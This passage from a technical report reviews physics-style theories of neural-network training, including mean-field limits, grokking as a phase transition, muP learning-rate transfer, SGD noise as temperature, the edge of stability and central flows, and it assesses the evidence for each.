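
U(a, w) = ⟨(f(x) − y(x)) a σ(w·x)⟩,

where the average runs over the inputs. U is low for neurons whose contribution would cancel the current error. Training moves neurons around but never creates or destroys one, so the density obeys a conservation law,

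∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇U),

where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to a and w. The same kind of equation describes dye that a current carries through water. Here the dye also determines the current, because U contains f, which is an average over ρ. The equation is closed, since the present distribution fixes its own rate of change.

Simon and colleagues credit this limit to three groups that worked on shallow networks around 2018. The population equation is most useful for networks with many neurons and few inputs, while the description by overlaps is compact for networks with few hidden neurons and many inputs. With hundreds of inputs, ρ is a density over hundreds of dimensions, which no computer can store on a grid, so to get a usable theory we have to find the few directions in which the density changes.

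### Each neuron against the background of the others

The molecules of an ideal gas do not interact with one another, whereas each neuron here responds to an error that all the neurons produce together. In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren compare the neurons to particles in the Sun's plasma. Each particle moves in a magnetic field that billions of other particles help produce, and removing any one particle would barely change the field.

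Mean-field theory rests on two assumptions. The background determines how each small part behaves, at least statistically, and the parts together make up the background. A background is a self-consistent solution if the parts, behaving as it determines, reproduce it. Supply and demand work similarly, since buyers and sellers each respond to a price that their combined decisions set. The first assumption can fail when parts interact mainly with a few neighbours, as atoms do in a flat sheet of magnetic material. In a fully connected layer, every neuron affects the same output, so the approximation is more likely to hold.

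In April 2026, Dmitry and Lauren, of the research organisation Principles of Intelligence, tested self-consistency in a network with two inputs and one hidden layer. The trained network's incoming weights formed a clover-leaf pattern when plotted in the plane. They then trained 2,048 single neurons independently, each from its own random start. Each neuron's target was the difference between the right answer and the trained network's output. Their incoming weights formed the same pattern, and combining the neurons into a new network gave a similar loss.

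As a control, Dmitry and Lauren repeated the procedure with the wrong background, taken from a network closer to the fixed-kernel limit. The new neurons did not match its distribution, which shows that a background doesn't automatically reproduce itself. The two judged the match by eye and by the loss, without measuring the distance between the distributions, and the task was very small.

A calculation can replace the separately trained neurons if training includes weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, and some random noise. After enough steps, the weights then settle into a stationary distribution. For a network with one hidden layer, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, use an approximation in which each neuron's incoming weights independently have a probability proportional to e^(−S(w)), with

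S(w) = A|w|² − (B/n)[Σ_d t(x_d)σ(w·x_d)]² and t(x) = (y(x) − f(x))/s².

The sum runs over the training examples, s² is the strength of the noise, and A and B are positive constants that depend on the weight decay. The first term favours small weights. The second favours neurons whose activation correlates, positively or negatively, with the remaining error across the training examples.

This distribution of neurons gives a kernel, the average of σ(w·x)σ(w·x′). Kernel regression with this kernel and a noise term gives the average output f. This output determines the error t, which enters S(w) again. Solving the theory means finding a value of t that these steps reproduce. If n goes to infinity while everything else stays fixed, the second term of S(w) vanishes and the kernel returns to its untrained value.

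The stationary distribution doesn't describe how training reaches it. In *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, Ringel (2025) defends starting with this distribution because dynamics out of equilibrium are much harder to calculate. He adds that networks with many spare weights have no obvious reason to get stuck before reaching it, and cites an argument that ordinary SGD ends up with roughly the same distribution.

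### Layers that interact only through kernels

In a network with several hidden layers, every layer could in principle affect every other in complicated ways. Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*, argue that in wide networks almost all of this complexity averages out, leaving two kernels per layer, one for the neurons' summed inputs and one for their activations. In an untrained network, each layer's kernel depends only on the previous layer's. In their theory, training makes it depend on the later layers too, so that each kernel shifts in a way that helps the layers above it reduce the error. They call the resulting relations "equations of state", the physicists' term for relations like the gas law.

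Within each layer, the summed inputs keep a nearly Gaussian distribution even after training has changed them a great deal. Training stretches the distribution in the directions that matter for the task. Seroussi and colleagues measure the strength of this effect by

χ = (1/n) Σ_c Σ_d t(x_c) Q(x_c, x_d) t(x_d),

where Q is the kernel before the adjustment. The double sum has as many terms as there are pairs of training examples, so χ can be large even when 1/n is tiny. This is the separation of scales in their title. Correlations between neurons and between layers become negligible in wide layers, while changes in the kernel are of order χ and have to be calculated in full. Width alone doesn't keep the distribution within a layer Gaussian. For that, many directions of comparable strength must dominate the kernel, which is plausible when there are many training examples and many inputs.

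They use as an example a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters, called channels, to every patch of its input. The variance of the filters along the one direction that matters grows by a factor of 1/(1 − χ). With 1,600 training examples, calculating χ from the error of the infinitely wide network gives 633/C, where C is the number of channels. The variance would grow 94-fold at 640 channels, and at 320 it would be negative, which is impossible. In the full equations, a larger variance reduces the error, which lowers χ and limits the growth. Their predictions matched trained networks at both sizes, including cases in which the trained network's typical test error was about half that of the infinitely wide one.

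This partly answers the objection that corrections in 1/n cannot describe large changes in the kernel. The equations of state assume that 1/n is small, but not that χ is. They also explain why the output scale matters. In fully connected networks with the usual division by √n, χ reaches 1 only when the layers have just a few neurons, too few for the averages to be reliable. With a smaller output scale, χ reaches 1 in wide layers too.

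Seroussi and colleagues tested the equations on small networks. They trained 20 fully connected three-layer networks on data from a teacher and compared the results with the equations' numerical solution. The predictions for the training error and the first-layer weights became more accurate as the width grew. The variance of the first-layer weights along the teacher's direction was two to three times as large as in an infinitely wide network, while the other directions kept their untrained variance. In a three-layer convolutional network, the increase along the teacher's direction was larger. The variance was 0.254 along the teacher's filter and 0.039 along random directions, and the weight distributions were still almost exactly Gaussian.

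There is less evidence for real images. Seroussi and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network with 256 channels on 2,048 CIFAR-10 pictures and examined the distributions. Most were close to Gaussian, but those along the strongest directions in the first two layers clearly were not. Correlations between layers were mostly around 0.001. The experiment supports the theory's assumptions for this network, but the researchers did not use the equations to predict its accuracy.

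### Modular addition and the abrupt change

Deviations from a Gaussian matter because neurons can also split into distinct groups. Rubin and colleagues use such a split to explain grokking, in which a network first fits its training examples but does badly on new ones, then much later abruptly improves on those too. Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022 in networks trained on small arithmetic tasks. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so that 400 + 3 = 2 on a clock with 401 hours.

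Rubin and colleagues consider a network with 1,000 hidden neurons that square their summed inputs. Each of the two numbers to be added has its own set of inputs, with one input for each possible value. The network's fixed kernel is useless for addition. Up to a constant factor, its value is 12 between a sum and itself, 6 between two sums that share a number in the same position, and 4 between all others. So 3 + 5 is no more similar to 4 + 4, which has the same answer, than to 200 + 17. A network with this kernel has to be trained on practically the whole table of 160,801 sums.

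A better solution uses waves. Suppose a neuron's weight for the first number p is cos(2πkp/401) and its weight for the second number q is cos(2πkq/401), where k is a whole number. Squaring the sum of the two produces, among other terms,

cos(2πk(p + q)/401),

which depends only on p + q and repeats every 401 steps, exactly as the task requires. Neurons with shifted waves can cancel the unwanted terms.

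The theory predicts when neurons adopt such waves. The symmetries of the task let Rubin and colleagues treat each frequency k separately. If r is the strength of a wave in a neuron's weights, its contribution to S is

401(r² − gr⁴ + hr⁶).

The r² term penalizes larger weights, and g grows with the square of the error divided by the noise. The r⁶ term comes from an extra penalty the authors added to make the calculation tractable, though they report qualitatively similar results with a more natural one. When g is small, the expression has a single valley at r = 0, so neurons have only small random waves. As g rises, a second valley forms at a substantial value of r, with a ridge between the two, and at g = 2√h it is as deep as the first. The factor of 401 turns small differences in depth into large differences in probability, so neurons start to occupy the second valley abruptly.

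Only some neurons switch at first, because those with waves reduce the error, which lowers g and makes the rest less likely to move to the second valley. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressed water vapour, where droplets form and relieve the pressure that would otherwise turn all the vapour into liquid. They calculate that, as the noise s² falls, this mixed state begins at about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and that the error shrinks by about 30% in between. Physicists call such a change a first-order phase transition.

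Rubin and colleagues trained no networks on modular addition themselves, but they point out that their predicted waves have the same form as those in Gromov's experiments (2023). Their calculation uses the whole addition table, which leaves no new sums on which to test generalisation. It therefore predicts an abrupt change in what the neurons represent at a certain level of noise, but not the fraction of sums a network must be trained on. Dmitry and Lauren overstate the match with real networks when they describe the result as verified to extremely high precision and say that it predicts the fraction of the data at which the change occurs.

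Their own experiments used a different task, whose target has a linear and a cubic part and depends on only one direction in the 150-dimensional input space. With 3,000 examples and 700 neurons, the cubic part began to appear once the noise fell to about 0.18, and the change became sharper as they enlarged the whole system. The distribution of neurons over 200 trained networks agreed well with the theory, including the rare neurons that pointed along the teacher's direction. Agreement was worse near the transition, where the theory predicts that finite networks will deviate from it.

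A fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part. The network needs far fewer because it can find the direction from the linear part, which is easy to learn, and then reuse it for the cubic part. The purely cubic target in the last section has no linear part to learn from. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs instead of its cube, but they have not proved it.

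In another experiment, with only 600 examples, they reduced the width from 2,800 to 700 neurons. At 700, the test loss stayed high for a long time and then dropped sharply, as in grokking. This is better evidence for the link between the transition and generalisation than the modular-addition calculation, although the theory did not predict when the drop would happen. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), which analyses modular addition under gradient descent, describes the move from lazy to rich training as the most promising explanation of grokking. It also reports a condition from earlier work, that the training set must be large enough to make generalisation possible but not so large that it is easy.

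### Following several layers through training

For one hidden layer, the equation for ρ describes gradient descent throughout training. Deeper networks are harder because the random initial weights between two hidden layers affect every step, so a neuron's input is correlated with its earlier activity. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) included these correlations in dynamical mean-field theory, which Dmitry and Lauren cite as the gradient-training counterpart of their own approach.

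Its macroscopic variables are kernels that depend on two times as well as two inputs. In each layer, one kernel compares the activations on input x at step t with those on input x′ at step t′, and another does the same for the backpropagated gradients. Given the kernels, each neuron follows its own random path, independently of the others in its layer. The kernels are in turn averages over many such paths. A computer can start from a guess for the kernels, simulate single neurons, recompute the kernels from them, and repeat until the kernels stop changing.

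The description is closed but large. With 100 inputs and 100 training steps, there are 10,000 combinations of input and step, and each kernel has an entry for each ordered pair of them, which makes 100 million entries. The theory is more useful for finding out how wide networks behave in general than for saving work on a particular one.

### Learning rates that carry over to larger models

Mean-field scaling also has a practical use in choosing learning rates. Developers can't afford to try many on a very large model, so they would like to find the best one on a small model and reuse it. This fails with the usual settings because the best learning rate changes with width.

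A hidden neuron in the middle of the network adds up n incoming activations, each multiplied by a weight. At the start the weights are random and about 1/√n in size, so the terms partly cancel and their sum is of order 1. A training step changes the weights in a pattern that matches the incoming activations, so the changes reinforce one another. If each weight changes by Δ, the sum changes by about nΔ, so Δ must be of order 1/n to keep the change in the sum of order 1. Adam, an algorithm commonly used to train language models, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate. When the width grows from 256 to 4,096, the learning rate for these weights should therefore fall by a factor of 16, while their initial size falls only by a factor of 4. Weights that connect a fixed number of inputs to the first hidden layer need no such reduction, so no single learning rate suits every layer at every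 width.

The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, collects these rules for all layers. In μP, each learning rate is η₀ times a power of the width, chosen so that every layer learns at a rate that neither vanishes nor explodes. According to Simon and colleagues, Yang and Hu (2021) showed that every choice of powers that gives stable and non-trivial training leads to one of two limits. The features are frozen in one and evolve in the other, which is the limit μP gives.

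Developers can then tune η₀ on a small model and use the same value for a large one. Simon and colleagues show results from Yang and colleagues (2022), who trained transformers of different widths on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The best learning rate fell as width increased under standard settings, but stayed nearly constant under μP.

The theory guarantees this only for sufficiently wide models, without specifying the width required. Real models have widths far smaller than the number of training examples, and the method saves money only if the best setting has already stabilized at the small model's width. Simon and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 that suggest a possible reason it often does: a few statistics of the network's spectra stabilize quickly as width grows under μP, and these approximately determine the best settings. This is evidence for a practical kind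 of closure, but it is empirical and doesn't follow from the infinite-width argument.

How to scale depth is less settled. Networks with residual connections have a stable limit of infinite depth if each layer's contribution shrinks as 1/L or 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. With 1/L, the signal changes smoothly from layer to layer, and with 1/√L it moves randomly, like a particle in Brownian motion. Transformers scaled in these two ways arrive at qualitatively different solutions, and Simon and colleagues write that it is not yet clear which limit matters more. They also list as future work transfer across other ways of growing a model, such as adding experts or processing longer text.

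### Are real networks approximations to an infinite one?

The success of μP fits what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to an infinite system, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. A finer grid reduces the error but takes more computation. Likewise, if the hypothesis is right, adding neurons and layers brings a network closer to its infinite limit, and finite size generally worsens performance but saves computation and data. Nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it.

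Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit of finite size would refute it if that benefit could not be obtained in any other way. Two results in this report show benefits of finite size, but both can be obtained in other ways. With division by √n, only finite networks learn features, but dividing by n lets infinite networks learn them too. Rubin and colleagues found that their networks learned the cubic part of the target when they became narrower. In their formulas, however, cutting the width to a quarter has the same effect on the neurons as dividing both the variance of the output weights and the noise by four.

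The hypothesis also depends on which quantities go to infinity together. An infinitely wide network with a fixed number of examples can fit all of them exactly, so this limit can't describe how the loss of real models falls as they and their datasets grow. Simon and colleagues think theories of this behaviour probably need limits in which data and model size grow in proportion. Dmitry and Lauren ask which limit best describes a particular mechanism within a model. They place the recognition of handwritten digits closer to the lazy, fixed-kernel limit and modular addition in the mean-field one. They consider it a mistake to ask which regime a whole model is in, because no real model is wide enough for either.

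Some features of large language models fit neither limit. In both limits, removing one neuron from a wide layer hardly affects the output, whereas removing a single super weight can make a model collapse.

The theory's other main weakness is depth. With one hidden layer and two inputs, a neuron is a point in a plane, and it is easy to see the population change shape. In a deeper layer, what a neuron computes depends on all the layers before it, which are changing at the same time. Dmitry and Lauren expect the theory to work best for shallow networks, or for shallow mechanisms inside deep ones, and less well for computations that rely heavily on many successive steps. Much of what language models do may be of this kind.

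Ringel raises a more general difficulty, which he calls the explainability paradox. If a theory gave simple, solvable equations for the outputs of a network trained on a particular dataset, solving them would replace training, and someone could write down a good image classifier with pen and paper. He considers this highly unlikely. He hopes instead that toy models capture behaviour shared by many networks, and that the effective number of parameters and settings is much smaller than it seems.

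## Training noise as temperature, and the limit on sharpness

Much of the effect of SGD's randomness depends only on the ratio of the learning rate η to the batch size B. This ratio acts like a temperature because it determines how widely the weights jitter around a good solution and how much the jitter raises the loss. Training on all the examples at every step removes this noise, and the learning rate alone then limits how sharply the loss can curve around the weights.

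### Averaging over the fast motion

The loss of a trained network is steep in a few directions and almost flat in most. With one direction of each kind, it looks like a river valley whose floor slopes gently downstream. If u is the distance from the middle of the valley and v the position along it, a simple formula for the loss is

L(u, v) = c(v) + ½h(v)u²,

where c is the height of the valley floor and h is the curvature across the valley. One step of gradient descent changes v by

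Δv = −η[c′(v) + ½h′(v)u²],

where c′ and h′ are rates of change along the valley. The weights may cross from side to side many times before v changes noticeably, so v responds only to the average of u². If this average depends only on v and the training settings, replacing u² with ⟨u²⟩ gives a closed equation for the slow motion. A piston in a gas moves in the same way, because it responds to a steady pressure although the molecules strike it one at a time.

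The term with h′ pushes the weights towards wider parts of the valley, even if the valley floor is no lower there. The strength of this push depends on ⟨u²⟩, which can come from random gradient errors or from a deterministic oscillation.

### The temperature of one direction

To find the effect of random errors, take a single direction with constant curvature h and let w be the distance from the minimum. The true gradient is hw. A batch of B examples gives this value plus a random error with variance s²/B, where s² is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. Each step of SGD multiplies w by 1 − ηh and adds η times a new random error, so it changes V, the average of w², to

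(1 − ηh)²V + η²s²/B.

V settles where the noise adds as much as the shrinking removes, at V = ηs²/[Bh(2 − ηh)]. The jitter then raises the average loss by ½hV, or

excess loss = ηs²/[2B(2 − ηh)] ≈ ηs²/(4B) when ηh is small.

For η = 0.1, B = 32 and s² = 1, the approximate formula gives 0.0008. The table lists exact values for four curvatures.

| Curvature h | Typical distance from the minimum, √V | Excess loss |
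|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.00079 |
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.00082 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.0016 |
| 19 | 0.041 | 0.016 |

Between the first two rows the curvature rises tenfold but the excess loss barely changes, because two effects nearly cancel: the weight wanders further in a flatter direction, but moving a given distance adds less loss. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the equipartition of energy in physics, where each direction of a gas molecule's motion carries the same average energy, ½kT. Setting ½kT equal to the excess loss gives a training temperature of ηs²/(2B), about 0.0016 in the example. The gas law for networks with normalisation layers adds a pressure and a volume to this temperature.

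### The linear scaling rule

Doubling both η and B leaves ηs²/(4B) unchanged, so the jitter stays the same. It also halves the number of steps w needs to settle, which is about 1/(ηh). Each step uses twice as many examples, so the network makes the same progress per example. This is the linear scaling rule, and it saves time because computers can process the examples in a batch in parallel.

Goyal and colleagues tested the rule on ImageNet in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017). They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and lost no accuracy with batches of up to 8,192 images, if they increased the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Accuracy fell with larger batches.

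The exact formula shows one reason for such a limit. At a curvature of 10, doubling the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2 brings ηh to 2, where the excess loss becomes infinite at any batch size, even though a larger batch reduces the noise. Many theorists model SGD with stochastic differential equations, which treat training as smooth motion plus random noise. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, point out that without noise these equations reduce to smooth descent, which is a poor model of full-batch training at large learning rates. The equations therefore can't be accurate for every combination of learning rate and batch size.

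The rule also changes with the algorithm. Liu and colleagues approximate Adam by a method that moves every weight by η, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. More noise makes more of these steps go the wrong way but doesn't lengthen them. The excess loss per direction is about 0.31ηs/√B, so doubling the batch size allows a learning rate only √2 times as large.

The ratio of η to B may also determine how easily a network leaves one minimum for another. In the theory of Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (*A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, 2020), the number of steps needed to escape a minimum grows exponentially with B/η. Chemical reactions slow down in a similar way as the temperature falls, because fewer molecules have enough energy to cross the barrier.

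### When the noise differs between directions

In real networks s² varies with direction, although we have treated it as uniform so far. Feng and Tu (2020) found this in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* by tracking a small network trained on MNIST digits. They followed the 2,500 weights between two hidden layers of 50 neurons each for ten passes through the data, late in training when the loss was changing slowly. They then split the motion into independent directions and measured the variance of the weights along each. To measure flatness, they moved the weights both ways along each direction until the loss had grown by a factor of e, and took the width F between the two end points.

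Feng and Tu found that the variance fell roughly as 1/F⁴ for several learning rates and batch sizes, whereas under a single temperature it would grow in proportion to F². The variance in a direction twice as wide was therefore about one-sixteenth as large, rather than four times as large.

Feng and Tu explain this by the differences between batches. Each batch has its own loss function, with a minimum slightly away from the overall one, and pulls the weights towards that minimum like a spring. The springs are stiffer in sharp directions, so the pull varies more from batch to batch there. Their theory gets the sign of the effect right but predicts 1/F² instead of 1/F⁴, a mismatch they attribute to the theory's approximations.

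The measurement is an imperfect test of the settled distribution because, by the researchers' own estimate, the weights needed a long time to settle and may still have been wandering. But incomplete settling can't reconcile the results with a single temperature, because weights still wandering freely under equal noise would have the same variance in every direction, and these did not.

The weights jitter less in flat directions for a second reason. Most programs go through the whole dataset once before repeating any example, so if one batch pushes the weights too far one way, the remaining batches must together push them too far the other way. The noise therefore partly cancels over a full pass. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated the effect for a quadratic loss. Above a certain curvature, which depends on the training settings,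 their results matched those for independent noise. In flatter directions, the variance was much smaller because the weights respond slowly enough for the pushes to cancel.

A gas evens out differences in temperature because its molecules exchange energy when they collide. In the quadratic model, the directions exchange nothing, so each keeps its own temperature. If the gradient variance in direction i is sᵢ², the excess loss there is ηsᵢ²/(4B), and the total is

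(η/4B)(s₁² + s₂² + …).

The ratio η/B therefore still raises or lowers all the temperatures together, but the directions no longer share energy equally. The total excess loss depends only on the sum of the variances, though this result is reliable only if the directions have had time to settle and few of them are flat enough for the cancellation to matter. The variances also change as the network learns, so setting η/B alone doesn't fix the temperature.

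### The edge of stability

The last row of the table has a much larger excess loss because ηh is 1.9, close to the limit of 2. Beyond this limit, w grows even without noise. With η = 0.1 and h = 21, each step multiplies w by 1 − 2.1 = −1.1, so w lands on the other side of the minimum, 10% further away. After 24 steps the distance has grown about tenfold. Training on a quadratic loss therefore fails if the curvature in any direction exceeds 2/η.

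A network's sharpness is the largest of its curvatures. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and four colleagues trained networks on all the examples at once and found that the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then hovered there for the rest of training. They called this regime the edge of stability. The finding contradicted the usual explanation of why gradient descent works, which was that the sharpness stays below 2/η. Simon and colleagues count the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

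Cohen and colleagues describe one such run. They trained a Vision Transformer, a transformer for images, on part of CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01, so the limit on sharpness was 200. The sharpness reached this limit after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the loss rose. Before training could fail, the sharpness dropped below 200 and the oscillation died down. The cycle repeated, and a second direction reached the limit after about 3,600 steps. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

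The river valley shows what brings the sharpness back down. Suppose the valley gets steeper downstream, with h(v) = v and c(v) = −0.01v, and take η = 0.3. The limit on the sharpness v is then 6.67. Each step multiplies u by 1 − 0.3v and changes v by

Δv = 0.3(0.01 − ½u²).

While u is small, v grows by 0.003 per step. Once v passes 6.67, u starts to grow and changes sign at every step. When u² exceeds 0.02, the bracket becomes negative and v falls. When v drops below 6.67, u shrinks and v can rise again. The two effects balance if u alternates between about 0.14 and −0.14 with v at exactly 6.67.

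Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) showed that the same feedback occurs in general loss functions. When the weights are displaced by u along the sharpest direction, the gradient gains an extra term, ½u²∇S, where S is the sharpness. The oscillation therefore makes gradient descent lower the sharpness as well as the loss. Older analyses did not capture this effect because they used a quadratic approximation of the loss, which has constant curvature.

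The feedback explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but not why it rises to that level. According to Cohen and colleagues, the rise remains unexplained. The limit matters only for networks whose sharpness would otherwise exceed it.

### Central flows

The individual oscillations are hard to predict, especially when several directions reach the limit together and affect one another. Cohen and colleagues predict the smoothed path instead. With one direction at the limit, their central flow is

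dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where w now stands for all the weights and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. They don't measure σ². They calculate the only value that holds the sharpness at 2/η,

σ² = 2(−∇L·∇S)/|∇S|².

In the valley example, this gives 0.02, the value at which u and v balance. When several directions are at the limit, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ². If no direction is at the limit, the extra term vanishes and the flow follows ordinary smooth gradient descent.

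The loss along the central flow never rises. The real network's loss is higher because its weights are usually on the valley walls rather than at the bottom. For one direction, the average difference is σ²/η, so the theory also predicts the smoothed loss curve.

Cohen and colleagues ran both gradient descent and the central flow from the same initial weights. They tested six architectures, three for images and three for sequences, on part of CIFAR-10 and on a number-sorting task. The central flow generally stayed close to the real weights, while smooth gradient descent without the sharpness term drifted far from them. The central flow also matched the network's outputs and the smoothed loss. In the Vision Transformer, it predicted the variance of the oscillations along each of three directions, although the oscillations looked erratic.

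The theory was less accurate at higher learning rates, after large spikes in the gradient, and in networks with ReLU, whose slope changes abruptly at zero. It was usually more accurate with squared error than with cross-entropy, the loss used for most language models. All these tests were small because computing the flow takes a lot of computation. The theory doesn't yet cover momentum or random batches, and with random batches it isn't clear that the weights oscillate around any predictable path.

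The central flow is an effective theory mainly because it removes the fast oscillation over time. It still follows every weight, and computing it also requires the gradient of the sharpness. However, it separates two effects of the learning rate. A higher rate moves the network faster along its path and also confines the path to regions of lower sharpness.

The same method helps explain RMSProp, which adjusts the step length for each weight and is equivalent to Adam without momentum. Cohen and colleagues found that RMSProp's oscillations steer it into flatter regions, where it can take longer steps. When the researchers removed this effect from the flow, the network moved into sharper regions and learned more slowly.

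Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow informally. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) derived it more systematically in a limiting case. He writes the loss as a steep valley plus a gentle slope of relative size ε. The weights cross the valley at every step, the sharpness rises and falls over roughly 1/√ε steps, and the network moves along the valley over roughly 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these timescales are about 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε shrinks, the oscillations get smaller and the path approaches the central flow.

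Berthier describes the result as a conjecture with strong support. The calculation assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η. He notes that artificial examples can violate this assumption and make the central flow fail.

### Thermodynamic laws for language models

Liu and colleagues apply the river valley picture to language model training. They divide the loss into a slow part, the height of the valley floor, and a fast part, the extra loss from jitter across the valley. The fast part should be proportional to the learning rate, provided the jitter has time to reach a steady level. This would explain why developers often keep the learning rate high for most of training and lower it at the end. The high rate moves the network quickly down the valley, and the final decrease reduces the jitter.

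They tested the prediction on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights and biases. Every run had the same 2,000 steps of gradual increase and 7,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0006, followed by 1,000 steps of decrease to a different final rate. Apart from the lowest rates, the final loss fitted a straight line,

loss = 3.145 + 110 × (final learning rate).

Lowering the final learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.0001 therefore lowers the loss by 0.055. The linear fit failed at very low final rates, and the best result came at about 0.00005, not at zero. The theory predicts this if the learning rate falls too fast, because the steps become too short for the weights to reach the bottom of the valley in time.

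Liu and colleagues estimate from the slope of the line and a measured noise level that about five million directions, or 4% of the total, are steep. This number is much less certain than the line, because it depends on the assumptions that Adam behaves like the simpler sign-based method and that all these directions have the same noise. All these runs used the same batch size, so they don't test how the excess loss depends on it.

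The valley model also predicts how fast the jitter cools. After a sudden drop in the learning rate to η, the gap between the excess loss and its new level shrinks as exp(−2hηt), where t is the number of steps. At η = 0.01 and h = 1, the gap shrinks by a factor of e every 50 steps. The best way to cool a single direction is to halve the learning rate at once and then lower it as 1/(1 + t/τ), with τ = 2/(hη), where η is now the rate before cooling began. A simulation with 10,000 directions of equal curvature confirmed this schedule. When the curvatures differed, the flatter directions took longer to cool, so no single τ was best for all of them.

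Liu and colleagues also tested for the push towards wider parts of the valley, which they call an entropic force. If this force is weak, progress along the valley depends only on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so 1,000 steps at 0.0012 make the same progress as 2,000 steps at 0.0006. They compared stable learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, ending every run at 0.0006 so that the jitter was equal. The loss curves roughly coincided when plotted against the sum, with slightly lower losses at the smaller rates. This suggests that the valley narrows a little downstream and that the force is weak, at least in early training, which was all they had the resources to study.

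Liu and colleagues match their results to all three laws of thermodynamics, but the parallels vary in strength. Their first law only divides the loss into two parts, and their second is that the jitter cannot fall below the level set by the new learning rate. The straight line is more valuable because the experiment could have contradicted it.

### Entropic forces

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, use the term entropic force for a different effect of finite steps and noise. They look for a modified loss on which smooth descent imitates SGD. To first order in the learning rate, and without weight decay, it is

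F = L + (η/4)⟨|g|²⟩,

where g is the gradient from one batch and the average runs over batches. In one direction without noise, a step of gradient descent with ηh = 0.1 multiplies w by 0.9. Smooth descent on L gives 0.9048, while smooth descent on F gives 0.9003. Ziyin and colleagues call the added term an effective entropy, and its gradient is the entropic force. It favours weights at which the batch gradients are small.

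The force can push a network from one set of weights to another that computes the same function. Suppose the first neuron of the earlier example, 2·ReLU(3x), is trained on the input x = 2. The output's derivatives with respect to the incoming weight and bias are 4 and 2, so their squares sum to 20. The derivative with respect to the outgoing weight is 6, and its square is 36. For the rescaled version, 0.2·ReLU(30x), which computes the same function, these two values become 0.2 and 3,600, making the added term far larger. Across rescalings, the term is smallest when the two values are equal, at about 26.8 each, so the force pushes the neuron towards that scaling.

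The entropic force therefore erases the trace of the initial scaling, which the neuron's conserved quantity would preserve if the steps were infinitely small. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, at a minimum of F without weight decay, the average squared gradient is the same for every layer of a ReLU network. They regard this as a form of equipartition, although the layers have equal average squared gradients rather than equal excess loss. Weight decay instead favours equal sums of squared weights across layers, so real networks end up between the two.

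In an experiment with a two-layer ReLU network, the gradients became more balanced as the added term fell, regardless of how the loss changed. A larger network, ResNet-18, gave a less obvious confirmation. When Ziyin and colleagues lowered its learning rate η after 100 passes through CIFAR-10, the squared gradient rose. The theory predicts this rise because a smaller η weakens the penalty on squared gradients.

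Ziyin and colleagues also claim a proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their theorem covers only networks without nonlinearities or weight decay, at the lowest point of F. Under these conditions, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of another, up to rotation and scale. They report the same alignment in an experiment with tanh networks. The result shows how noise can select one representation among many that give the same function, but the proof does not cover vision or language models.

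Noise can also lead to sharper solutions, contrary to a common belief that SGD always leads to flat ones. In a linear network with two inputs and two outputs that learns to copy its inputs, the sum of the curvatures is at least 8. If the labels for both outputs are equally noisy, Ziyin and colleagues' formula gives 8. If the noise variance in one output is a hundred times smaller than in the other, it gives 18.7. In experiments with a similar network, the theory correctly predicted which settings would bring the sharpness to the limit of 2/η.

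It doesn't explain what happens as a network approaches that limit. In one run, the sharpness and the added term rose together late in training, although the force should have lowered the added term. Ziyin and colleagues attribute this to higher-order effects in η, which they leave out. Cohen and colleagues had already tested a squared-gradient correction for full-batch training. The correction described training slightly better than ordinary smooth descent did while the sharpness was below 2/η, but it failed once training reached the edge of stability.

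## An ideal gas law for networks with normalisation layers

SGD gives the weights a temperature, but a gas law also needs a pressure and a volume. *Can Training Dynamics of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Explained by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) defines both for scale-invariant networks, whose output does not change when all their weights grow or shrink by the same factor. The pressure is the weight decay, and the volume is half the squared length of the weight vector. With these definitions, small image classifiers closely obeyed pV = RT in most of the settings tested. But the predictions that could be tested on these classifiers also follow from scale invariance alone, so testing them gives little evidence about whether the weights behave like a gas.

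### Why the weights settle at a fixed length

Let w be the list of all d trainable weights and r its length, so that r² is the sum of their squares. The loss L of a scale-invariant network stays the same as w gets longer or shorter along its own direction. Its slope in that direction is therefore zero, so the gradient is perpendicular to w:

w·∇L(w) = 0.

The same holds for the gradient g from any single batch, because the loss on each batch is scale-invariant too. The length of the gradient depends on r. If w is twice as long, turning it by the same angle takes a step twice as long, so the loss changes half as fast and the gradient is half as long.

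A step perpendicular to w always makes w longer, just as walking in a straight line along the tangent to a circle takes you away from its centre. Weight decay pulls the weights back by multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. By Pythagoras, the squared length after one step is

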